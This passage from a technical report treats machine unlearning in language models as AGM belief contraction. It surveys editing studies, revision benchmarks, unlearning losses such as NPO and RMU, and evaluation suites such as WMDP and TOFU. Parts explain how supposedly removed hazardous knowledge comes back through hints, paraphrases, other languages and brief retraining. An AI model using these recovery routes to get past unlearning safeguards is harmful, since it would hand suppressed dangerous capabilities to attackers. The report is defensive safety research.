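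Suppose a model knows a method *m* for making a certain virus more contagious. It therefore also knows *c*, that someone could make the virus more contagious. If a developer makes the model forget *c*, it must also lose *m*, because *m* implies *c*. But the recovery postulate requires it to keep believing *c* → *m*, that if the virus can be made more contagious, *m* is the way to do it. Any user could then get the method back by telling the model *c*, for example by mentioning a news report that a laboratory has done it.

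Recovery is less dangerous if the target is the method itself, since a user who can state the method doesn't need the model to repeat it. The danger arises when the target is a weak or general claim and the secrets are the details that imply it.

The cellar example shows how the operations differ. In this table, each world gives the truth values of *p*, *q* and *r* in that order, and Anna begins with only the world 111.

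| How Anna gives up *r* | Worlds she then considers possible | Starting beliefs she keeps | What she regains on hearing *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full meet contraction | 111, 110, 100, 010, 000 | none | everything |
| The operator † | 111, 110 | *p*, *q* | the rule |
| Contraction of the belief set, keeping *q* and the rule | 111, 010 | *q*, the rule | *p* |
| Contraction of the belief base, removing *p* | 111, 011, 010 | *q*, the rule | nothing except *r* |

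The last two rows preserve the same two starting beliefs. They differ only in the world 011, where the key is in the cellar but not in the blue box. When that world is included, hearing that the key is in the cellar doesn't tell Anna that it is in the box. A developer with a secret wants the extra loss in the last row, which would be waste for an honest agent.

The developer requires that, for every hint a user might give and every secret the hint should not reveal, the agent considers possible a world where the hint is true and the secret is false. This requirement contradicts recovery when the hint is the target and the secret is another belief the agent lost.

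A developer can keep AGM contraction and avoid the contradiction by enlarging the target. If Anna has to give up both *r* and the conditional *r* → *p*, she can add 010 and 011 and reach the last row of the table. But the developer then has to list a conditional for every combination of hint and secret. Ten hints and ten secrets would require up to a hundred conditionals, and an unanticipated hint could still work.

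Some hints will reveal a secret whatever the developer does. If a hint and the protected beliefs together imply a secret, the secret is true in every world that fits them both, so no operation can meet the requirement. For example, *p* is such a hint for *r* as long as Anna keeps *q* and the rule.

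## Whether language models have beliefs that can be contracted

Both theories assume an agent like Anna, who has definite beliefs and accepts whatever follows from them. If a language model isn't such an agent, it may be unclear what "the model no longer believes *r*" means, and the proofs about what else must be given up with *r* may not apply.

### Whether a model believes anything

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether norms of coherence apply to language models. They distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks norms that apply to her, while a toaster is arational because no such norms apply to it.

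Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model's ability to name the capital of France isn't enough to show that it knows the capital and therefore believes it. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow doesn't know anything about animals. Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, but say that a belief must also count as defective if it is false. Falsely believing that you are the head chef of a French restaurant is a mistake in a way that imagining it is not.

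By this standard, a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs. The purpose of its internal states is to help predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and an inaccurate picture of the world would serve that purpose better if it improved prediction. Developers commonly train the model further to give answers that people rate highly. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the raters reward truthfulness, truth becomes part of the states' purpose, and the states can become beliefs. They concede that the raters can only reward what the raters themselves think is true.

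They treat consistency in the same way. The world people learn from contains no contradictions, but the internet text a model learns from contains many, so there is no reason to demand consistency from a model that only has to predict such text. The demand makes sense once a model's states aim at truth, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

Whether a model has beliefs or only predicts text matters less for hazardous knowledge than it does for philosophy. A model that reliably completes a dangerous protocol is no safer because it is only predicting text. For unlearning, it is enough that a model can supply information and that some of this information follows from the rest. But if a model only predicts text, there is reason to doubt that its answers will stay coherent when someone changes one of them.

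### Measuring how strongly a model believes something

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a measure of credence, or strength of belief. They ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, as(*p*), and all those that dissent, ds(*p*). The credence is then

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

Suppose a model assents to *p* with probability 0.06, dissents with probability 0.02 and otherwise says that it can't discuss the subject. Its credence in *p* is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75, although it refuses 92% of the time. The measure could therefore expose some of the cases that worried Tan and Gong, where a model suppresses knowledge without losing it, but not all of them, because Hofweber and colleagues intend it only for models that don't lie. A model that has learned to give wrong answers about *p* would get a low credence even if it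 still knew the right ones.

It is also unclear which credence in *p* would count as having forgotten it. An AGM agent who contracts by *p* believes neither *p* nor its negation, which suggests a credence near 0.5. But someone who knows only that a key is in one of a house's ten rooms should have a credence of about 0.1 that it is in the cellar.

### Editing a fact in the weights

Researchers edit a language model by changing its parameters, or weights, so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, such as what Beyoncé's latest album is called. They often describe this as belief revision. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) examine this comparison in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* and find twelve open problems with it. The first five concern the definition of the task, the next three tests, and the last four whether models have editable beliefs.

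| Problem | What is unclear |
|---|---|
| Background beliefs | What a model should conclude from new evidence depends on what it already believed, which evaluators haven't checked. |
| Many possible worlds | If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, which country would they be from? |
| Complete corrigibility | A model should accept any edit, but who can list the consequences of the moon being made of cheese? |
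| Missing context | An edit arrives without a source, evidence or a conversation to help interpret it. |
| Coherence at all cost | How much computation should go into keeping beliefs consistent? |
| Annotating entailment | If a new species is a vertebrate, how likely is it to be venomous? |
| Vague claims | Are "half of Americans" really "living paycheck to paycheck"? |
| Error correction | Most tests turn true answers into false ones, which doesn't show how well a method fixes mistakes. |
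| Agent or simulator | Does a model have one set of beliefs, or does it express those of different authors in different contexts? |
| Agent or database | Does a model aim at consistency, or does it just store what people put in? |
| No learned update mechanism | Why would a few training steps on one sentence set off a rational revision? |
| Editing credences | A model can express doubt in its probabilities or in its words, and an edit may change the wrong one. |

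Anna faced the problem of many possible worlds when she had to choose between *p* and *q*. Hase and colleagues say that it typically arises when someone denies a true fact. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, they could live in many other places, and we would have little reason to prefer one. Contraction still requires a choice about which supporting beliefs to give up, even though it doesn't require a new address. The possibility that models are simulators is more worrying for unlearning, because a developer might remove a fact from the answers a model gives as a helpful assistant but leave it available when the model writes as someone else.

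To test edits against known right answers, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They made some facts depend on others, so that where a person studied affected their likely job. They then trained a small model of 83 million parameters on 204 million tokens of sentences about this world, and it memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 true facts. A statistical model based on counts from the same sentences served as an ideal Bayesian reasoner, one that updates its probabilities exactly as the evidence requires. The table shows how often the small model's answers matched the ideal reasoner's after edits that should have changed a dependent fact.

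| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The same kind of fact about another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent kind of fact about another subject | 98% | 98% |

One edit changed the place where Grace Stone Coates studied to San Salvador University. In the artificial world, this made "politician" her most likely occupation instead of "Hollywood producer", but the edited model didn't make the inference. It didn't even accept the sentence stating that the new claim about her education "is true".

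The edit thus did almost no damage to unrelated beliefs, but it also barely affected the beliefs that should have changed with it, much as when Anna crossed *r* off her list and kept everything that implied it. The figure of 1% may be too harsh. The ideal reasoner inferred a person's occupation only from the place of study, but the training text also stated occupations directly, and someone who had read those statements could reasonably keep believing them. The model was also tiny and had memorised sentences containing "and", "or" and "not" without learning what these words mean. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better.

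### Changing beliefs in the prompt

Large models can follow an argument, so researchers can simply tell them that something has changed. *AGM-Bench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, does this with 2,400 synthetic scenarios. It tests revision, where new information arrives, but revision and contraction are closely linked. By a principle known as the Harper identity, an agent can contract by φ by keeping only those beliefs that she would also hold after learning that φ is false:

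*K* ÷ φ = *K* ∩ (*K* \* ¬φ)

Here \* stands for revision. If learning ¬φ would make an agent give up an unrelated belief, contracting by φ in this way makes her give it up too.

All seven models in the test usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions. But they systematically violated inclusion, which in revision limits what an agent may add, and preservation, which protects beliefs that the new information doesn't affect. Over a series of revisions, the models both kept retracted information and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Two models trained to reason, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on single revisions but got worse faster over a series. Both date from early 2025, so the results may understate what current models can do. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) tested about 30 older models and found that those good at updating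 often did worse when no update was necessary.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) came closer to contraction by withdrawing a premise without asserting its negation. In the simplest task, a model has to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose B has both priority and the highest score. The model chooses B, and the researchers then withdraw B's priority. The right answer is still B, because B still has the highest score. In the matching cases, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

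Ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters all answered the first question correctly. The table shows their average accuracy after the withdrawal, on this task and three existing ones, when they answered directly and when they wrote out brief reasoning first.

| Task | Answer should stay: direct | Answer should stay: with reasoning | Answer should change: direct | Answer should change: with reasoning |
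|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI (tracking events) | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

On three of the four tasks, the models tended to abandon a conclusion when one of its supports was withdrawn. Some of the errors on the two logic tasks were unrelated to withdrawal, since the models had answered only 63% and 53% of the original questions correctly. The averages also combine very different results from individual models. When the correct candidate stayed the same, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly 91% of the time and the larger Qwen3-14B only 17%.

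Asking five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised their accuracy on cases where the answer should stay the same by only 3.2 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of one task, raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points on that task. But models fine-tuned on choosing candidates improved by only 2 to 6 points on the other tasks, so they may have learned the pattern of the task more than a general way to reassess evidence.

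The improvement from reasoning is the most important result for unlearning. A developer who asked only for direct answers would often have concluded that a model had lost a belief it could derive again in a sentence or two.

### From the prompt to the weights

A withdrawn premise stays in the conversation, and the model has to disregard it. A perfect score would show only that the model can reason as if it lacked the premise. Park and colleagues therefore treat unlearning as a related but separate problem.

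We also can't infer from a model's good reasoning in the prompt what a change to its weights will do. When a developer retrains a model to forget *r*, an algorithm adjusts the weights until certain outputs become less likely, without giving the model a chance to reason about the change. Hase and colleagues point out that models learn from a fixed body of text, which gives them no practice at revising beliefs when the world changes. They find it hopeful that models sometimes rely more on informative sources during fine-tuning, but this is far from a mechanism that would find *p* and *q* when someone removes *r*.

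The weights may not contain a single belief set to contract. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) checked whether the probabilities that models state follow basic rules, such as that logically equivalent claims should be equally probable. Models frequently broke the rules when they gave the probabilities in separate conversations, while the stronger models mostly followed them within one conversation. This suggests that models produce much of their coherence during a conversation. Reasoning also brought their updates closer to those of an ideal Bayesian. But coherence in one respect doesn't guarantee it in another. In Samanta, Magesh and colleagues' *BayesBench* (2026), models that got better at inferring a hidden quantity didn't reliably get better at predicting what would follow from it.

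Prompt tests are relevant to the proof that no agent can forget *r* while knowing *p*, *q* and the rule, because the proof holds only for agents that combine what they know. A developer removing hazardous knowledge should assume that the remaining knowledge will be combined, even if today's models do this poorly, because a user can ask a model to reason for longer or give its answers to a better model.

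### Training described as belief change

Training is formally linked to the AGM theory for one very simple kind of network. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) considers networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output counts as 1 if it reaches a threshold and as 0 otherwise. If we treat each input as an atom, every combination of inputs is a possible world, and the combinations for which the network outputs 1 define a belief set.

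Aravanis trained a network with three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, to output 1 when at least two of them are 1. At first it output 1 for every combination of inputs, which corresponds to believing only tautologies. Its belief set then became Cn({*a* ∨ *b* ∨ *c*}), then Cn({*a* ∨ *b*}), and finally the correct rule.

In earlier work, Aravanis had proved that every training step, from a belief set *K*₁ to a belief set *K*₂, amounts to a revision followed by a contraction:

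*K*₂ = (*K*₁ \* φ₁) ÷ φ₂

That theorem used full meet operations, which tend to discard far too much. The 2025 theorem covers a whole training run with a single pair of better-behaved operations, which satisfy Darwiche and Pearl's conditions on repeated change. It assumes that the output for each combination of inputs changes at most once during training. Aravanis says this often happens in practice but is not guaranteed.

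The result is weaker than it sounds, because we choose φ₁ and φ₂ after seeing where the step led. If *K*₁ and *K*₂ have no worlds in common, φ₁ describes *K*₂. If they overlap, revising by φ₁ leaves only the shared worlds, and contracting by φ₂ adds the rest of *K*₂. The earlier theorem therefore applies to any step, including one that ruins the network, so we can't use it to distinguish good unlearning from bad.

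Aravanis's larger example is also very far from a language model. In it, a network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones using 30 images of 100 black or white pixels each. The atoms are pixels, so the "beliefs" only record which images the network classifies as ones. A language model's inputs are long sequences of tokens, so a belief set built the same way would describe which texts produce which outputs, not where a key is.

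### Keeping beliefs in an explicit store

Contraction is much easier to guarantee if the beliefs are stored outside the network. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) pairs a language model whose weights are fixed with a graph of causal claims. Each arrow in the graph represents the claim that one thing directly causes another, and has a confidence between 0 and 1. The system's beliefs are the arrows whose confidence is above a threshold, and it deletes an arrow when evidence pushes its confidence too low.

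Chang and Geng prove that deleting an arrow satisfies versions of closure, inclusion, vacuity and success. The proof is short because they assume that deletion adds no arrows and leaves the other arrows unchanged. Recovery needs a separate operation that restores the arrow when new evidence supports it.

But closure here only means that the graph still contains no loops, not that the belief set contains everything that follows from it. Suppose the graph has an arrow from fertiliser to algae, one from algae to dead fish, and one directly from fertiliser to dead fish. Deleting the direct arrow satisfies the success condition, yet anyone can still follow the other two and conclude that fertiliser kills fish. To remove that conclusion, the system would have to cut every path, as Hansson's kernel contraction breaks every argument for a belief. A program can list the paths in a graph, which nobody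 can do for a language model's weights.

The guarantee also applies only to the store. The language model keeps whatever it learned in training, so deleting a claim from the graph removes it from the whole system only if the model didn't learn it in training and can't infer it.

### Knowing how

Even a perfect theory of contraction would remove only propositions, but a hazardous capability is partly know-how. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something can't consist in knowing facts, because if acting intelligently always required consulting a fact first, consulting that fact intelligently would require another fact, and so on forever. A model that helps someone find out why a laboratory culture died may be using a diagnostic skill that no list of sentences captures.

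Language models show signs of a similar gap between stating something and using it. Chang and Geng describe a test in which GPT-4o considered whether eating chocolate helps countries win Nobel prizes. After a critique, the model acknowledged that national wealth drives both, but still concluded that the evidence weakly supported a positive relationship. If models have this gap, one might also keep a skill after it can no longer state the related facts.

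One reply follows Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something is knowing, of some particular way, that it is a way to do it. This view has some appeal for a model that helps people through text, since users receive only sentences, such as "if the mixture turns cloudy, lower the temperature". A developer could then try to remove a set of such conditionals. But a skilled adviser can handle cases nobody has thought of, so the list would have no natural end, and many of its entries would also be good advice for harmless work.

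A better reply is that only the facts need to be removed. If a capability requires both certain facts and the skill to use them, removing either one removes the capability, just as Anna can give up a conjunction by giving up one part. The theories can specify the removal of the facts, and the model can keep the general skill, which benign users need. This approach fails if users can easily supply the facts themselves, a problem that Shumailov and colleagues call "ununlearning". It also fails where the capability is almost entirely skill. For example, a model that finds security flaws in software may need few facts beyond the code the user gives it.

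## Turning the postulates into tests for unlearning

A logician can prove that a contraction operation satisfies the AGM postulates, but a developer who has changed a language model's weights has no such proof and can only question the model, inspect its internal states or train it further. To specify unlearning, the postulates have to become tests that use these methods.

Hase's talk *Beyond Retain and Forget Sets* comes closest to proposing this. It treats unlearning as a special case of rational belief revision, in which a model gives up an old belief without adopting a new one and ends in a state of "appropriate uncertainty". The talk cites the AGM paper but doesn't go through the postulates.

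### What the methods optimise

Let *F* be the forget set and *R* the retain set, each made up of prompts *x* with answers *y*. Let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model being trained answers *x* with *y*, and π₀(*y* | *x*) the same probability for the original model. Each method adjusts the weights to minimize a loss.

The simplest loss is that of gradient ascent:

mean over *F* of log π(*y* | *x*)

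Ordinary training raises this quantity, so lowering it amounts to running training backwards on the forget set. But a logarithm has no lower limit, so the loss can keep falling long after the model has stopped giving the answer. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows for a simple classifier that an example it has already forgotten still moves the weights by a roughly constant amount at every step. The paper calls the result catastrophic collapse. In a case from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model asked about the professions of an invented author's parents repeated the word "always" hundreds of times.

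Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' remedy. Let *k* = π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*), which is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. The loss is

(2/β) × mean over *F* of log(1 + *k*ᵝ)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss can't fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the same update as gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight of 2*k*ᵝ/(1 + *k*ᵝ). The weight is 1 at the start. If β = 1 and the answer has become a hundred times less likely, the weight is about 0.02, so the model mostly stops changing. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

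Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's internal states. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, *h*(*t*). As Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, set it out, RMU's forget loss is

mean over *F* of Σₜ ‖*h*(*t*) − *c* × *u*‖²

Here *u* is a random direction that stays fixed during training, *c* sets how far the states should move along it, and the sum runs over the tokens of a forget text. If all the states end up at the same point, later layers can't distinguish them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. An early version, CUT, used a less arbitrary direction, found by subtracting the model's state for "You are an expert at bioterrorism" from its state for the same sentence with "novice" in place of "expert".

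None of these losses protects anything, so developers usually add a weighted retain loss:

−(mean over *R* of log π(*y* | *x*))

Some developers instead penalise any difference between the new and original models' probabilities on those examples, and RMU penalises any difference between the two models' internal states.

### Seven postulates as tests

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, review what the main benchmarks measure. TOFU uses invented authors. Its main score measures whether the unlearned model and a model retrained without the forget set give right answers similar probabilities relative to wrong ones. MUSE uses books and news articles. It also has a retrained model, but for most forget questions it simply counts less word overlap with the original answer as better. RWKU tests knowledge of real people and things in many ways. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about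 biological, chemical and computer security. Neither RWKU nor WMDP has a retrained model for comparison.

Nobody appears to have published a mapping from the AGM postulates to tests of unlearning. The mapping in this table is original to this report, and other readings are possible.

| Postulate | What the unlearned model must do | Loss that addresses it | What benchmarks measure |
|---|---|---|---|
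| Success | Never reveal the target, whatever anyone tries | Every forget loss, on the forget examples | Wrong answers, low word overlap or accuracy near chance |
| Inclusion | Assert nothing the original model didn't believe | Training on "I don't know", in part | Very little; a confident error usually counts as forgetting |
| Vacuity | Stay the same if the original model never knew the target | None of those above | Nothing |
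| Extensionality | Come out the same however the forget set words the target | None of those above | Paraphrased questions, in some benchmarks |
| Closure | Keep no set of facts from which the target follows | None | Only tests of deep unlearning |
| Relevance | Keep everything that shares nothing with the target | The retain loss, on the retain examples | General exams and retain questions |
| Recovery, reversed | Not regain the other lost knowledge on hearing the target | None | Relearning attacks, in part |

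Relevance here means Parikh's condition, which supplements the AGM postulates. The table omits the two conjunctive postulates because they compare the results of forgetting different targets. Testing them would take separate unlearning runs from the same starting model.

### Success and inclusion

Success is a claim about every possible prompt, so a test can refute it but never prove it. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, also train a simple classifier to predict the forgotten tokens from the model's internal states, in case the knowledge is still there but no longer reaches the output.

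Gradient ascent and NPO also optimize for the wrong state. Both losses are smallest when the target answer has zero probability, whereas an agent who has contracted by *r* is undecided about *r*. Suppose that, when asked whether the key is in the cellar, a model says "yes" with 90% probability and "no" with 10%. If training drives the probability of "yes" to zero and the model still has to answer, it says "no" every time. It has revised its beliefs by ¬*r*, which violates inclusion.

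For WMDP's four-option questions, Shkabrii and colleagues therefore aim for 25% accuracy, the rate of random guessing. This is better than aiming for zero, because a model would have to identify the right option to avoid it every time. But a model could reach 25% by picking one option with complete confidence on every question and being wrong three times out of four. Accuracy alone can't distinguish that model from one that gives each option a probability of 25%. An evaluator who cares about inclusion has to look at the probabilities.

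Open-ended questions raise the same difficulty. In an example from Shkabrii and colleagues, the original model has learned that a fictional author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. After unlearning, it answers that the father was an actor and the mother a professor of literature. A model retrained without the author's biography also makes up occupations (a doctor and a military officer), so the unlearned model has behaved correctly by that standard, but it fails the inclusion postulate because it has acquired two false beliefs. The stricter verdict seems right for hazardous knowledge, because false instructions might frustrate an attacker but could injure a student who asks how to handle a culture safely.

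Training a model to answer "I don't know" avoids the invented professions, but Shkabrii and colleagues point to evidence that further training on ordinary data can undo learned refusals. If that happens, the model still knew the answer when it said "I don't know", so the training had taught it a new falsehood.

### Vacuity

NPO eases off as an answer becomes improbable, but this does not make it respect vacuity. Its weight depends on how far the probability has fallen since the start, and every example starts with *k* = 1, so a fact the model never knew gets the same initial weight as one it knows perfectly. Gradient ascent has no such weight, and RMU moves the states for every token in the forget texts, whether or not the model knew the facts in them.

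Li, Wang and colleagues describe a variant that does better, weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's term by the token's current probability raised to a chosen power. If the model gives the key word of an answer almost no probability, that word has almost no effect on the weights. The protection is incomplete because even a sentence full of unfamiliar facts contains predictable words, such as "was" and "the", that still affect the weights.

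A developer can also check whether the model knows a fact before trying to remove it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* turns each fact into a multiple-choice question with an extra option, "Unknown". It counts the fact as known only if the model picks the right answer with enough confidence, after correcting for the model's tendency to be over- or underconfident. This check plays the same role for a real model as the condition in conditional forgetting does for Anna.

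An evaluator could test vacuity directly by running a method on facts invented after the model's training and measuring how much else changes. TOFU can't be used for this test because its models always learn the biographies before unlearning begins.

### Extensionality and the squeezing effect

Most tests of whether unlearning depends on wording train on one version of a fact and ask about another. Yoon and colleagues report that paraphrases, questions in other languages and questions that mix several topics often bring back supposedly forgotten content. These results violate the success postulate, since a model that still believes an equivalent of the target still believes the target. Under extensionality, if one developer unlearns a fact from an English forget set and another unlearns it from a French one, the two models should also be the same in every other respect. None of the benchmarks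 Yoon and colleagues review makes that comparison.

Li, Wang and colleagues explain why rewording defeats gradient ascent and NPO. A model's probabilities for all possible answers add up to 1, so when one falls, others must rise. Suppose the exact answer has a probability of 60%, a paraphrase 30% and a wrong answer 10%. If training reduces the exact answer's probability to zero and the others grow in proportion, the paraphrase rises to 75%. Unlearning would then seem completely successful on a test that counts only the exact answer, even though the chance that the model reveals the fact has fallen only from 90% to 75%.

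They call this the squeezing effect. In one of their examples, the original model answered that the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model answered "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and its word overlap with the new answer was only 0.20.

To find out whether this was typical, they sampled many answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. A second language model judged the most probable answers to be closest in meaning to the target. Early in training, both gradient ascent and NPO made these answers more likely. The effect faded under gradient ascent, which later wrecked the model, but persisted under NPO.

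Their remedy is to suppress what the model would otherwise say most confidently, which they call its "beliefs". (These are just probable outputs, with no requirement that they be consistent or closed under consequence.) One version samples complete answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. The other changes the target of the forget loss at each position from a single token to a mixture:

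(1 − λ) × the forgotten token + λ × the model's most probable tokens

On TOFU, the first version scored 0.60 on the combined measure of forgetting and usefulness in one setting with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 0.53 for NPO. In another setting, it scored only 0.64 to NPO's 0.63. On WMDP's biology questions, it lowered accuracy to 26%, about the same as NPO. Accuracy on the general exam MMLU fell from 58% before unlearning to 54% with the first version and 44% with NPO. RMU kept 55% on MMLU, but its biology accuracy was slightly further from chance.

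This comes closer to extensionality, but it finds equivalent answers by their probability rather than their meaning. A French version of the answer is an unlikely reply to an English question, so sampling would probably miss it.

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves that suppressing a wider range of answers can move the unlearned model away from one retrained without the forget set. Suppose the retrained model would give an answer from some group 30% of the time, and the unlearning method allows that group at most 5%. The two models must then differ by at least 25 percentage points on that group. Hsiao's case may well be an example. A model that had never read about her might still guess that she writes in English, as many authors do, so NPO's answer to that one question isn't clear evidence of failure. Better evidence comes from the wider comparison,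 in which NPO's answers stayed much closer in meaning to the originals than a retrained model's did.

### Closure

Every loss above is an average over separate examples. If *r* is in the forget set and *p* and *q* are in the retain set, the forget loss suppresses *r* and the retain loss preserves *p* and *q*, but no term connects them. Closure can therefore affect the loss only through the choice of examples.

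Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) turn it into a test in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They start from a list of facts the model knows and a list of rules for combining them, and look for minimal deep unlearning sets, which contain just enough facts that the target no longer follows once they are removed. These sets correspond to the minimal cuts through Hansson's kernels, except that Wu and colleagues keep the rules fixed, while Anna could give one up.

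There are usually several such sets, so they credit a method with the one it comes closest to removing:

recall = the largest share of any minimal set that the method removed

Accuracy is then the share of all the other facts that the model still knows. A perfect method scores 1 on both.

Recall can overstate forgetting. By definition, removing only part of a minimal set leaves the target derivable. A method that removes three of the four facts in a set gets a recall of 75%, but anyone who can apply the rules can still work out the target. The test also depends on having a complete list of rules, which is realistic for the family relationships Wu and colleagues use but much less so for virology.

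### Relevance

The retain loss is meant to protect unrelated knowledge, but it can protect only what the retain set represents. Li, Pan and colleagues collected retain texts on biology and computing to accompany their hazardous texts, but found that CUT worked better with general text from Wikipedia, because the related texts risked reteaching the model what it had just forgotten. They therefore improved forgetting by leaving the knowledge closest to the target unprotected. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* warns that benchmarks tend to have the same gap.

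Shkabrii and colleagues designed a sharper test with 1,024 invented people, each with an occupation and a university subject. The model must forget some people's occupations but keep their subjects. If we treat the two facts about each person as separate atoms, they share nothing, so Parikh's condition protects the subject. RMU cut accuracy on the subjects from 99% to 19%, while their own method kept it at 97%. Their method only makes the internal states statistically independent of the next token, rather than collapsing them to a point.

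Some changes outside the forget set are appropriate results of forgetting rather than collateral loss, though. Hase asks what else should change if a model forgets who was British prime minister in 2020. Perhaps it should also become less sure how many men have held the office. If so, a retain set that tested this number would penalise the model for responding correctly. Hase argues that researchers "have to move beyond forget/retain sets" for this reason, but admits that people disagree about which of these changes are desirable.

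### Recovery

For hazardous knowledge, the test should be the reverse of recovery. If a model lost a belief *p* along with *r*, being given *r* again shouldn't restore *p*. None of the training losses addresses this, because they all depend on the model's current behavior, not on how it would behave after a hint.

The closest existing test is a relearning attack, in which an evaluator briefly trains the unlearned model on related material and then questions it again. Atil and colleagues note that such attacks often recover hazardous knowledge. An attack can work for two reasons. The model may never have lost *p*, which violates the success postulate, or it may have lost *p* but kept the conditional *r* → *p*, as the recovery postulate requires of an AGM agent. Giving the same hint to a model that never learned *p* would provide a useful baseline, since some hints are enough to guess *p* without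 having learned it.

### Matching a retrained model

Many researchers specify unlearning by data instead. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this standard and call work on WMDP capability suppression. Training involves chance, so they compare distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if the unlearned model has the same distribution as a model retrained without the forget set. A common approximate version requires, for every set *S* of possible models,

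Pr(unlearned model in *S*) ≤ eᵋ × Pr(retrained model in *S*) + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026), in *Coherent Information Deletion*, derive the same standard from first principles for an ideal Bayesian. They ask which beliefs should replace the current ones when someone withdraws part of the data. They define a measure of how much information a candidate answer loses or wrongly adds, and prove that exactly one answer brings it to zero:

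new belief in *h* ∝ P(*h* | all data) / P(deleted data | *h*, remaining data)

Here *h* is a hypothesis, and ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. The answer equals the belief the agent would have formed from the remaining data alone.

Suppose Anna at first thinks a key is equally likely to be in the cellar or the attic. She then reads the diary and three letters that record where it is, and each document independently makes the cellar four times as likely relative to the attic. Her odds are now 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 to 1 in favour of the cellar. Deleting the diary divides the odds by 4, leaving 64 to 1, and then deleting a letter leaves 16 to 1. Deleting the two documents in the other order, or both at once, gives the same result. Montcho and colleagues require any coherent deletion rule to have this property, whereas the result of contracting by one belief after another can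 depend on the order.

Deletion gives a unique answer because the instruction specifies a document and Anna knows what each document contributed. Contraction starts from a conclusion to be given up, and a belief set doesn't record where its members came from. Similarly, with belief bases, there is only one way to remove *p* from Anna's base but several ways to change it so that *r* no longer follows.

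Uniqueness also requires that the deleted data had some chance of appearing under every hypothesis. If the diary had ruled out the attic, Anna's belief in the attic would be zero, and the formula would require her to divide zero by zero. She could not work out from her current beliefs what she would believe without the diary, so she would have to go back to the letters. Reversing an announcement in dynamic epistemic logic requires a choice for the same reason.

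Bayesian deletion also satisfies a version of recovery. If Anna reads the diary again, she multiplies her odds by 4 and returns to exactly the odds she had before the deletion. This helps someone who deleted the diary by mistake, but it also lets an attacker who has the deleted documents restore everything the deletion removed.

A language model doesn't store the contribution of each document, so we can't apply the formula to it directly. Cong and colleagues approximate the correction by adjusting the model's answers. They train one small assistant model on the forget set and similar retained examples, and another on those retained examples alone. Whenever the main model chooses a token, they subtract the first assistant's scores and add back the second's. The main model's weights don't change, so by Yoon and colleagues' definitions this is a filter and not unlearning.

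A more basic problem with gradient ascent is that it may be unable to reach the retrained model, even if the standard defines a unique target. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) considers two simple models that learned the same data in different orders. Gradient ascent moves them apart exponentially fast, so after enough steps at least one must be far from the retrained model.

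### What a retrained model can still work out

Even after Anna deletes the diary, she is more than 98% sure that the key is in the cellar (odds of 64 to 1). Yoon and colleagues accept the equivalent result for language models. They think an unlearned model may keep any capability that a model retrained without the forget set would still have.

This happens even with invented facts. According to *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), models retrained without TOFU's forget set still give a considerable number of answers containing the target knowledge, probably because the retained biographies resemble the missing ones. Retained and forgotten data are likely to overlap more for real hazards, and *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) accordingly calls the forget set only a "partial" proxy for what people want removed.

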